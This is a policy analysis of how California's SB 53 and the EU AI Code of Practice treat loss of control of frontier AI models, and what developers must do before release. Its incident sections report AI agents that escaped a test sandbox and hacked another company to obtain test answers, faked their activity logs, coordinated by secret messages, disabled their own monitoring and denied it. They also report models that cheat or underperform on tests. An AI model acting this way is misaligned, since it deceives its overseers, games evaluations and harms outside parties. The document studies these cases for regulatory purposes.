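# Loss of control of AI models in California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice: what developers must do before release

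## The two instruments and the models they cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI are two sets of rules for companies that develop the most capable AI models. SB 53 is a statute, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Code, which dates from July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, a binding EU regulation.

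Both instruments address several kinds of large-scale harm, including biological attacks and AI-enabled hacking. They also address loss of control, which roughly means that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. Many of the duties apply before release, while the developer still holds the only copy of the model.

### Models, weights and release

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model produces useful text, code or images. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

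A developer can release a model in two ways. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer can cut off access to a hosted model but cannot retrieve downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

"Release" here covers two legal terms, "deploy" in SB 53 and "placing on the market" in the EU. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software. This applies to both hosted and open-weight models. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count, so lending a model to an outside tester is not a release. "Placing on the market" means first supplying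 a model in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. A model launched in the United States in September and in the EU in November therefore has two release dates.

Internal use is the developer's own use of its model, for instance to write software or run experiments. It can start months before release, and some models are never released. Both instruments cover internal use in part.

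### SB 53: a developer bound by its own rules

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A company knows how much computing it intends to use when it plans a training run. Capability might be a better yardstick, but nobody can measure it before the model exists. The definition is based on the computing that the company itself has used or intends to use, so lightly fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model does not appear to make a firm a frontier developer.

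A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, the statute's term for the gravest harms it covers. Large frontier developers must also have a framework, a written set of rules for assessing and reducing those risks, and publish summaries of their risk assessments.

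The framework is the centre of the law. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" it. The statute has a list of ten subjects that the framework must cover. Several bear directly on loss of control:

- the thresholds at which the developer considers a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies once a model reaches them
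- its review of both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- the security of unreleased weights against transfer by internal or external parties
- the risks of internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight

The statute leaves each developer to choose the thresholds and safeguards in its framework, and a developer that releases a model in breach of its own framework breaks California law. The developer may rewrite the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

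*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains this design as a response to a dilemma. Rules that come too early may lock in bad policy, and rules that come too late leave the public exposed. SB 53 leaves risk management to the companies, which have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and lawmakers can use in later laws. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

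The law's weakness is that it gives cautious legal departments a reason to prefer vague wording, because a company that promises less has fewer commitments to breach. Publication encourages more specific wording, since customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the frameworks. The strength of that pressure will depend on whether anyone reads the documents closely.

### The AI Act and the Code

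In the EU, the binding duties come from the AI Act. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and mostly concerns documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

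Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong in this second group once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the Californian figure, so the EU rules cover more models. The threshold is also less rigid, because a provider can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. The rules apply regardless of the company's revenue or location, provided that it places the model on the EU market.

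Articles 53 and 55 are short and general, and the Code supplies the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53, and the third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55. Only the safety chapter concerns loss of control. It too calls for a framework, but it gives the company much less discretion. Before release, signatories must carry out a full risk assessment following prescribed steps, and the assessment must cover loss of control even if they think their model doesn't pose that risk.

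The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* stresses that the Code creates no binding obligations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* says that signatories get a simpler way to show compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the two articles. A signatory could follow every measure and still fall short of Article 55, and a company that never signed could satisfy it.

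### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign in the summer of 2025. The Commission's list has since become shorter, with 21 full signatories in September 2026. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, ServiceNow and 13 less widely known companies: Cohere, Aleph Alpha, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Bria AI, Dweve, Almawave, Domyn, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Many of these are small firms with no model near the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them.

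Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list of signatories either.

Providers that have not signed the Code must still comply with the Act and show that they do through what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". xAI must do this for transparency and copyright. The Code remains a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, because the Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis. In this analysis, the provider compares its own measures with the Code's and explains how they still satisfy the Act where they differ.

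### Why both texts name loss of control

The phrase "loss of control" entered California's statute through an expert report. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of AI researchers, who reported in June 2025. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature quotes a passage from their report that lists several dangers, ending with "loss of control". In July 2025 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments that expanded SB 53 into a transparency law based on the group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

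In the legislative findings at the start of SB 53, the Legislature expressed concern that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" unless developers take reasonable precautions. Its examples were hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Findings impose no duties, but a court may use them to interpret the sections that do. They are useful here because the operative definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, not to "loss of control".

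In Europe, the idea was already in the AI Act. The systemic risks listed in recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, include unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The Code's drafters cited that recital as a legal basis for the duty to identify risks.

The EU Code's description of loss of control changed between drafts. The first draft, from November 2024, had a brief entry about the inability to control powerful autonomous AI and treated the automation of AI research as a separate risk. By the third draft, in March 2025, the entry had become a long description of failures to oversee and control autonomous models. The final text describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists the autonomous creation or improvement of AI among the possible sources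 of that loss. This wording is easier to apply because an evaluator can test whether a model can be shut down, whereas "inability to control" doesn't specify what control means.

### What changed in 2026

SB 53 appears not to have been amended in 2026, although it was under pressure from the summer onwards. OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the state maintained that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the bill. In August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

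On 18 September Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directed a state agency to study several changes, including a "kill switch" for frontier models and a definition of reportable incidents that would cover a range of loss-of-control cases. The agency responded two months later, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its response. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing at every stage and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown.

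These recommendations need legislation. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that Californian bills usually take effect the following January unless two thirds of the legislature vote for urgency, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.

California enacted two related laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as a state-recognised framework for AI auditing. Moses notes that neither requires developers to undergo an audit. The thresholds in SB 53 may also change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model and of both classes of developer.

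The EU amended the AI Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which the Council approved in final form in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The package delays some requirements and simplifies others for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. It also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, starting in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The changes keep the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

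The timetable for general-purpose models did not change. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, can enforce the duties from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. The duties became enforceable for new models on schedule, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported. This suggests that the Omnibus left Articles 53 and 55 substantially unchanged, though a provider should still check the consolidated text. The Code is still the July 2025 version.

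### One model under both sets of rules

An invented case shows how the duties fit together. A company had revenue of $2 billion in 2025 and has signed the Code. On 2 March 2026 it decides on a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, its first above either threshold. It starts training on 1 April and releases the model, in hosted form, in California and the EU on 1 October.

| Date in 2026 | SB 53 | AI Act and Code |
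|---|---|---|
| 16 March | No duty yet | Last day to notify the Commission that the model will pass 10^25 operations |
| 1 April | The company becomes a large frontier developer and needs a published framework | Lighter evaluations begin, at trigger points that the company sets |
| 13 April | | Last day to confirm its framework, four weeks after notification |
| 20 April | | Last day to give the AI Office the unredacted framework |
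| April to September | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Assessment and risk reduction continue |
| Before 1 October | Review of risk assessments and safeguards, as the company's framework describes | Full assessment of systemic risks, including loss of control |
| 1 October | Last day to publish the transparency report | Last day to give the AI Office the Model Report, which covers the model's risks and safeguards |

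The EU duties start earlier than California's because the duty to notify arises once a company knows that its model will cross the threshold, whereas California's duties start when training begins. The dates for the framework come from the Code, while the deadline for notification comes from Article 52 of the Act and binds all companies, including those that haven't signed the Code. The AI Office could not have penalised a missed deadline in April at the time, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026.

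If the model had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, it would fall outside SB 53, but every EU duty would remain. If the company's revenue were $100 million, SB 53 would require a basic transparency report and incident reports, but no framework. If the company had released the model in the EU in June 2025, the AI Office could not enforce the rules against it until 2 August 2027. Publishing the weights instead of hosting the model would not change any entry in the table.

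## Deciding whether a behaviour counts as loss of control

When a model does something its developer didn't intend, the developer has to work out whether the behaviour falls under SB 53, the Code, both or neither. Often it falls under only one, because California's definition depends on how much harm could follow, while the Code's depends on whether people can still steer, change or switch off the model. SB 53 separately defines "critical safety incidents", which are events that have already happened, and none of the well-known events of 2026 clearly meets that definition.

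### Catastrophic risk, element by element

Loss of control enters most of SB 53's duties through the definition of catastrophic risk. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the definition combines a large harm, a contribution from the developer and a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
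- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the statute defines neither word. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable company in the same position would have anticipated it, and material if it is serious enough to influence a decision. Neither word sets a probability threshold, so a developer can't settle the question by estimating the chance at one in a thousand. Foreseeability also changes with events. Before July 2026, a developer could perhaps have argued that nobody expected a model under test to break into another company, but that argument is no longer available.

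The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. These words cover every stage of the model's life, so a half-trained model, weights stored on a server, and an agent that writes code for its own developer can each pose a catastrophic risk before any customer has used them. The definition does not end the developer's part in the risk once somebody has downloaded the weights.

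One of these activities need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so the developer's part doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one. Harm from a model combined with other software is excluded if the model made no material contribution. Agents nearly always act through other software, such as browsers and coding tools, so a developer can't rely on this exclusion merely because someone else's program was involved in causing the damage. The exclusion would apply if, for example, a factory's control software failed and the model had only written the maintenance log.

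The harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. Property can be intangible, so it may include data and software, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If an attack destroys $200 million worth of a bank's records and the bank's shares then lose $5 billion, only the $200 million counts under SB 53. It's less clear whether lost sales, ransoms and repair bills count. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, refers to damage to "rights in money or property", but the enacted text mentions only property.

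All of this harm must arise from a single incident. Sixty unconnected accidents with one death each would not meet the threshold, even if the same model caused them all. The statute doesn't define where one incident ends and the next begins. If a thousand copies of a model attack a thousand companies on one afternoon, following a shared plan, the attacks look like one incident, but they probably don't if they are spread over a year and each starts from a different customer's request.

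"Evading the control" is also undefined, but the wording gives two clues. First, the model itself has to do the evading. If a person strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and the model then follows that person's orders, the developer has lost control, but the model hasn't evaded anyone. The committee's analysis supports this reading, because it describes the framework as separating risks of misuse from risks of "model evasion". Second, the "or" in "developer or user" means that evading either one is enough. An agent that disables its developer's monitoring because a customer told it to has arguably evaded the developer, even though it obeyed the user.

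The definition has two final exclusions. The first covers information that is already publicly accessible, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model of any size). This exclusion matters for weapons but hardly at all for evasion. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. If a model escaped control during a lawful military operation, lawyers could argue over whether the escape was part of the government's activity.

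The list of conduct reflects the state expert group's recommendation to focus on marginal risk, meaning dangers beyond those that society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, each kind of conduct on the list would previously have required expert knowledge. That explanation fits weapons and hacking better than evasion, since no human expert could have supplied a program that escapes its owner. The committee gives a more convincing reason for including evasion, which is that frontier models can act with little or no human prompting.

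### Why evasion alone is not enough

A model can evade control without posing a catastrophic risk. If a coding agent ignores an order to stop and keeps renaming files for ten minutes, it has clearly evaded its user's control, but nobody could foresee this causing more than 50 deaths or a billion-dollar loss. If the same agent ran switching equipment for a regional power grid, ignoring orders for ten minutes could plausibly cause both.

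The definition concerns risk, so a behaviour can count even if it caused no harm. A harmless escape during a test may be the best evidence a developer has that a catastrophic risk exists. Even if nothing was damaged, the developer has to consider what the same behaviour could lead to with wider access, better tools or a more capable successor.

Developers can also spend too long on the word "evading", because the category for unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes has the same harm threshold and covers many of the same incidents. If a company leaves an agent to work alone overnight and it breaks into a hospital's computers, it has carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. The risk of that happening counts whether or not the agent evaded control. Evasion matters most for harms that are neither crimes nor attacks, such as those caused by an agent that keeps operating industrial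 equipment after its operators have tried to stop it.

### The Code's definition

Appendix 1.4 of the Code describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Losing any one of the three abilities is enough. For example, a company might be able to shut down a model that it can't direct, or direct a model well enough day to day but fail every time it tries to retrain it. Because the definition includes the word "reliably", an off switch that fails one time in ten would also count as a loss of control.

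The appendix then lists where such risks may come from:

- misalignment with human intent or values
- self-reasoning, which elsewhere in the Code includes a model's ability to know that it is under evaluation
- self-replication and self-improvement
- deception
- resistance to changes in its goals, and power-seeking
- creating or improving AI models or systems autonomously

These are possible sources of the risk, but loss of control can happen without them. For example, people could lose the ability to shut down a model that had never deceived anyone. A model that deceives its testers may still be fully under control, but the deception is a warning sign. Samwald and colleagues define deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, such as when a model notices it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. SB 53 refers to "deceptive techniques" without defining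 them, so a Californian lawyer might well borrow the European wording. The Code's other sources of risk include collusion with other AI models, the level of human oversight and how easily someone could steal the weights.

Read literally, the Code's definition covers even relatively minor failures. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that a model that cheats to get a high score on a test arguably meets it already, because its user can't reliably direct it to do the task. They also cited a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after being told to change nothing. By contrast, they thought it implausible that any model then on the market would meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". They warned that a loose definition encourages false alarms,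 and that the public may come to regard loss of control itself as a speculative worry.

One of the Code's opening recitals partly covers this question. When in doubt, signatories should interpret the list of risks in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Under that definition, the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One cheated test meets none of these conditions, but a general tendency to cheat might meet some or all of them if thousands of businesses rely on the model to check their accounts or code.

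Borderline behaviours also matter less under the Code, because signatories must assess loss of control regardless. They include a doubtful behaviour in that assessment as evidence or as a scenario to examine. In California, the definition of catastrophic risk limits what a framework must address, so a developer that reads it narrowly has less to assess.

In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The enacted law contains no such requirement. A developer's framework could therefore cover all ten of the statute's subjects without mentioning shutdown, whereas a signatory of the Code has to consider shutdown because it is part of the Code's definition of loss of control.

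### When an event is a critical safety incident

SB 53 distinguishes catastrophic risks, which might happen, from critical safety incidents, which have happened. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and two of them directly concern control. One of these involves injury and the other involves deception.

The injury limb covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Even a minor injury to one person is enough, so the threshold for harm to people is far lower than it is for catastrophic risk. Property damage doesn't count, so this limb would not apply if an escaped agent destroyed $900 million worth of data and hurt nobody. A loss above $1 billion could come under another limb, which covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The statute doesn't explain whether "loss of control" here means the same as "evading the control" in the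 other definition. "Loss of control" seems wider, since a developer could lose control through its own mistake, without the model evading anything.

The deception limb is the only one of the four that requires no harm. It has five elements, and an event must satisfy all of them:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques.
2. It uses them against its developer, so misleading a customer isn't enough.
3. Their purpose is to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
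4. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
5. The manner in which it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last element brings back the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The deception must show that harm on that scale has become more likely, even if no such harm has occurred. The statute does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase. A developer could use its own earlier assessment of the model, the risk from the previous model, or the risk if neither model existed, and these baselines could produce different answers.

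The remaining category covers unauthorised access to, changes to or transfer of the weights, but only if death or bodily injury results. Some of these categories used to be wider. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that late changes to the bill narrowed certain incident types to those that "actually result in harm", and attributed this to concerns from the bill's opponents.

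The whistleblower section of SB 53 defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly. There, theft of model weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property, and the definition extends to foundation models below the computing threshold. The wider definition protects more of a company's security staff, because the section covers employees whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not change what the company must report.

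The Code's counterpart is the "serious incident". Samwald and colleagues list several types, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches such as cyberattacks and the self-exfiltration of weights. The model's involvement can be indirect, and there is no minimum number of victims. Unlike SB 53, the Code also has a term, "near miss", for an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Signatories must take near misses into account when they identify risks.

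### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own models during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some safety filters for the test and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and that Hugging Face stopped it by itself days before OpenAI connected it with the test. OpenAI's ability to shut the agents down was of little use during those days because the company didn't know it needed to.

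At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Pho, who covered the hearing for Mission Local, that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with the statute in more detail. Because there were no injuries and financial loss was limited, only the statute's deception provision could apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, though one could also say the agents had simply used every means available. They thought the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure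 hacking on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They considered materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish, since the breach fell far short of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

Their reading of the exception is better than KQED's claim that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls, so a hacking test isn't exempt merely because it is a test.

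The evidence of deception has grown stronger since Arnold and Llerena wrote. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local's summary, it found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. It is hard to describe faking a log that the developer relies on as anything except a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring. Snow had testified about two weeks before the investigation was published. In its later statement, the office defended a narrow law in general terms and didn't address the logs.

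The state's conclusion on the remaining element, increased risk, is defensible but not obvious. The breach did little damage, but the statutory test depends on what the deception demonstrated. Hundreds of agents cooperated, falsified records and attacked a company unconnected to the test to get a better score. A developer that had rated such behaviour as unlikely would have to raise its estimate of what the models might do with a more dangerous goal. Some of the facts needed to decide this point are still missing because the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

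Anthropic's cases look similar but raise different issues. Between late July and early September, the company disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, and without deception, the deception limb can't apply. It is also doubtful that the models evaded anyone's control, since they had been instructed to attack and people had mistakenly given them internet access. California's category of unsupervised cyberattacks fits better,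 but Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

In October OpenAI described two cases that come closer to the wording of the deception limb. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. SB 53 covers deception used *to* subvert monitoring, and an agent that switches off a monitor because it misread its permissions hasn't necessarily deceived anyone at that point. The later denial is deceptive, and it arguably also subverts monitoring if it delays someone turning the monitor back on. The agent that denied nothing falls outside the limb unless it misled OpenAI in some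 other way.

### Five cases under both texts

The table applies the definitions to five situations. It assumes a model large enough for both SB 53 and the Code's safety chapter.

| Case | SB 53: catastrophic risk? | SB 53: critical safety incident? | Code: loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a test environment and breaks into another company | Yes, if such a break-in could foreseeably lead to harm above the threshold | California said no for Hugging Face; the deception limb is arguable if the agent hid its actions | Yes, if the agent acted against its instructions; also a serious incident if the breach is serious |
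| Somebody, or the model itself, copies the weights out; no harm yet | Possibly, depending on what the copy could do | No, because nobody has died or suffered injury | Yes if the model did it and nobody controls the copy; a thief's copy is mainly a security breach |
| An agent weakens its monitoring and denies it | Possibly, depending on what it could do unobserved | The closest fit to the deception limb; increased risk is the hard part | Yes, if people can no longer reliably direct the agent; deception is a listed source |
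| A criminal uses a downloaded open-weight model | Not as evasion; possibly as weapons help or an unsupervised crime | Usually only if the harm passes the catastrophic threshold | Probably not, since a human still directs the model |
| Society slowly comes to depend on systems that nobody can switch off | No, because there is no single incident | No | Arguable; the wording fits better than the listed sources do |

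Whether copied weights count as a loss of control can depend on who copied them. The Code's glossary uses one term, "(self-)exfiltration", for a transfer by the model or by an unauthorised person, and either can be a serious incident. But the definition of loss of control refers to "humans", not to the developer. A thief who runs a stolen copy on rented machines can still direct it and turn it off, so humans still control it. If the model copied itself to machines that nobody is watching, humans may have lost control altogether. Under SB 53, neither event counts as an incident until somebody is killed or injured, and by then it may be impossible to recover the copy.

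California's definition, oddly, covers a criminal's use of an open-weight model more easily when the criminal supervises the model less. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to extort money from hospitals and approves each step personally, the conduct has human oversight, so it appears to fall outside the category for unsupervised crimes. If the same criminal starts the model on Friday and leaves it unsupervised until Monday, the category applies. Help with weapons counts in both situations, unless the information was already available elsewhere. Under the Code, this kind of misuse belongs mainly with the separate risks for cyberattacks and for weapons, which signatories must also assess. The developer's inability to shut down the downloaded copy is a reason for caution before publishing the weights, but it doesn't mean that humans have lost control of the model.

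Slow dependence is the hardest of the five cases. Suppose hospitals, payment networks and freight companies come to rely on a model so heavily that switching it off would stop deliveries of food and medicine, and nobody dares to do it even though the off switch still works. SB 53 doesn't cover this, because the model hasn't evaded anyone's control and no single incident has occurred. The Code's phrase about losing "the ability" to shut down a model could include a practical inability as well as a technical one. However, the sources of risk in the appendix all concern the model's own behaviour or nature, which counts against that reading, because the cause here is its customers' choices. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because its nature is uncertain. A cautious signatory could assess slow dependence as a different systemic risk, since the Code also requires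 signatories to look for other systemic risks, and its examples include risks to critical sectors and to economic security.

### Is California's threshold too high?

The best argument for a high threshold is that AI models often misbehave. METR found that models "routinely" tried to cheat on its hardest tests, as Arnold and Llerena noted. If developers had to report every such case, the Office of Emergency Services would receive so many reports about cheating on tests that it could easily miss the important ones. A dollar threshold is also more predictable than a word like "serious". Business groups that opposed parts of SB 53 complained that subjective terms lead to conflicting interpretations, particularly in research, where experts disagree about what counts as a risk.

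SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in property damage has a precedent in disaster planning. Stix and colleagues cite a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. The 12 concrete scenarios they found in the research literature ranged from about $30 billion in damage to human extinction, so the kind of loss of control that researchers usually write about would easily pass California's threshold. But the same federal assessment set the threshold at only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI-caused blackout could be a national-level event by that measure and still fall 90 per cent short of SB 53's threshold.

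Politics also influenced SB 53, because Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener's broader bill. In July 2026, the week OpenAI disclosed the breach, Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law and that its supporters had worked to write a bill Newsom would sign. By September he was more critical, telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill", and that the people who had dismissed such risks as science fiction had been wrong. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

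Wiener's claim about SB 1047 is plausible, though nobody can test it. That bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to hire outside auditors, and its penalties extended to property damage, theft and imminent risks to public safety. It is unclear whether an auditor would have noticed the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but the criticism of SB 53 doesn't depend on that. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that the public would usually know about already, so a report would add detail but seldom a warning. A report of the fourth kind, deception by a model, could provide a warning, but the developer must first conclude that catastrophic risk has increased. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to supply the information needed to reach that conclusion.

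One proposal is to use narrow categories for demanding disclosures and wider ones for light duties. An incident report under SB 53 is a very light duty, requiring only a date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The proposal would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no harm has followed. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

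It seems right to use different thresholds for frameworks and incident reports. The high threshold is reasonable for deciding which dangers a framework must address, because that duty is expensive and the dangers are extreme, but it is poorly suited to deciding which incidents developers must report. California could widen the list of incidents, as several proposals would, without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. Some reports would be false alarms, but each would be only four lines long, so the state could manage to read them.

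## What can be undone after a model is released

An incident report is useful only if somebody can still act on it. For most products, the obvious action is a recall. A car maker, for example, asks owners to bring in faulty cars and keeps the cars until they are repaired. For an AI model, "recall" can mean three operations, and a developer may be able to carry out one but not the others.

### Three meanings of "recall"

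- ending access: the developer stops running the model for its customers
- retrieving copies: the developer gets back, or destroys, every set of weights that has left its machines
- reversing effects: somebody repairs what the model has already done, for instance by restoring files it deleted or replacing passwords it stole

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure aiming to have it returned, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawal is a measure aiming to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both definitions concern systems (models built into usable software), but the Code adopts the Act's definitions where they exist, so they are the natural guide to what the Code means. Switching off a hosted model for existing customers is therefore a recall, even though nothing is returned. Because the definitions depend on a measure's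 aim, a measure can count as a recall even if it fails.

### Ending access: the withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the only way to comply was to disable both models for every customer.

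The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described this as a fragile truce.

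The order relied on export controls. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, the United States had never before enforced such controls to restrict access to an AI model. They had previously governed transfers of technology, but this order targeted "mere usage", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the government's wider approach as de facto licensing.

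Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow flaw, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* also called it a recall. The recall only ended customers' access. They had never held the weights, so there were no copies to retrieve. Any code they had written with Fable during its three days on the market stayed in place.

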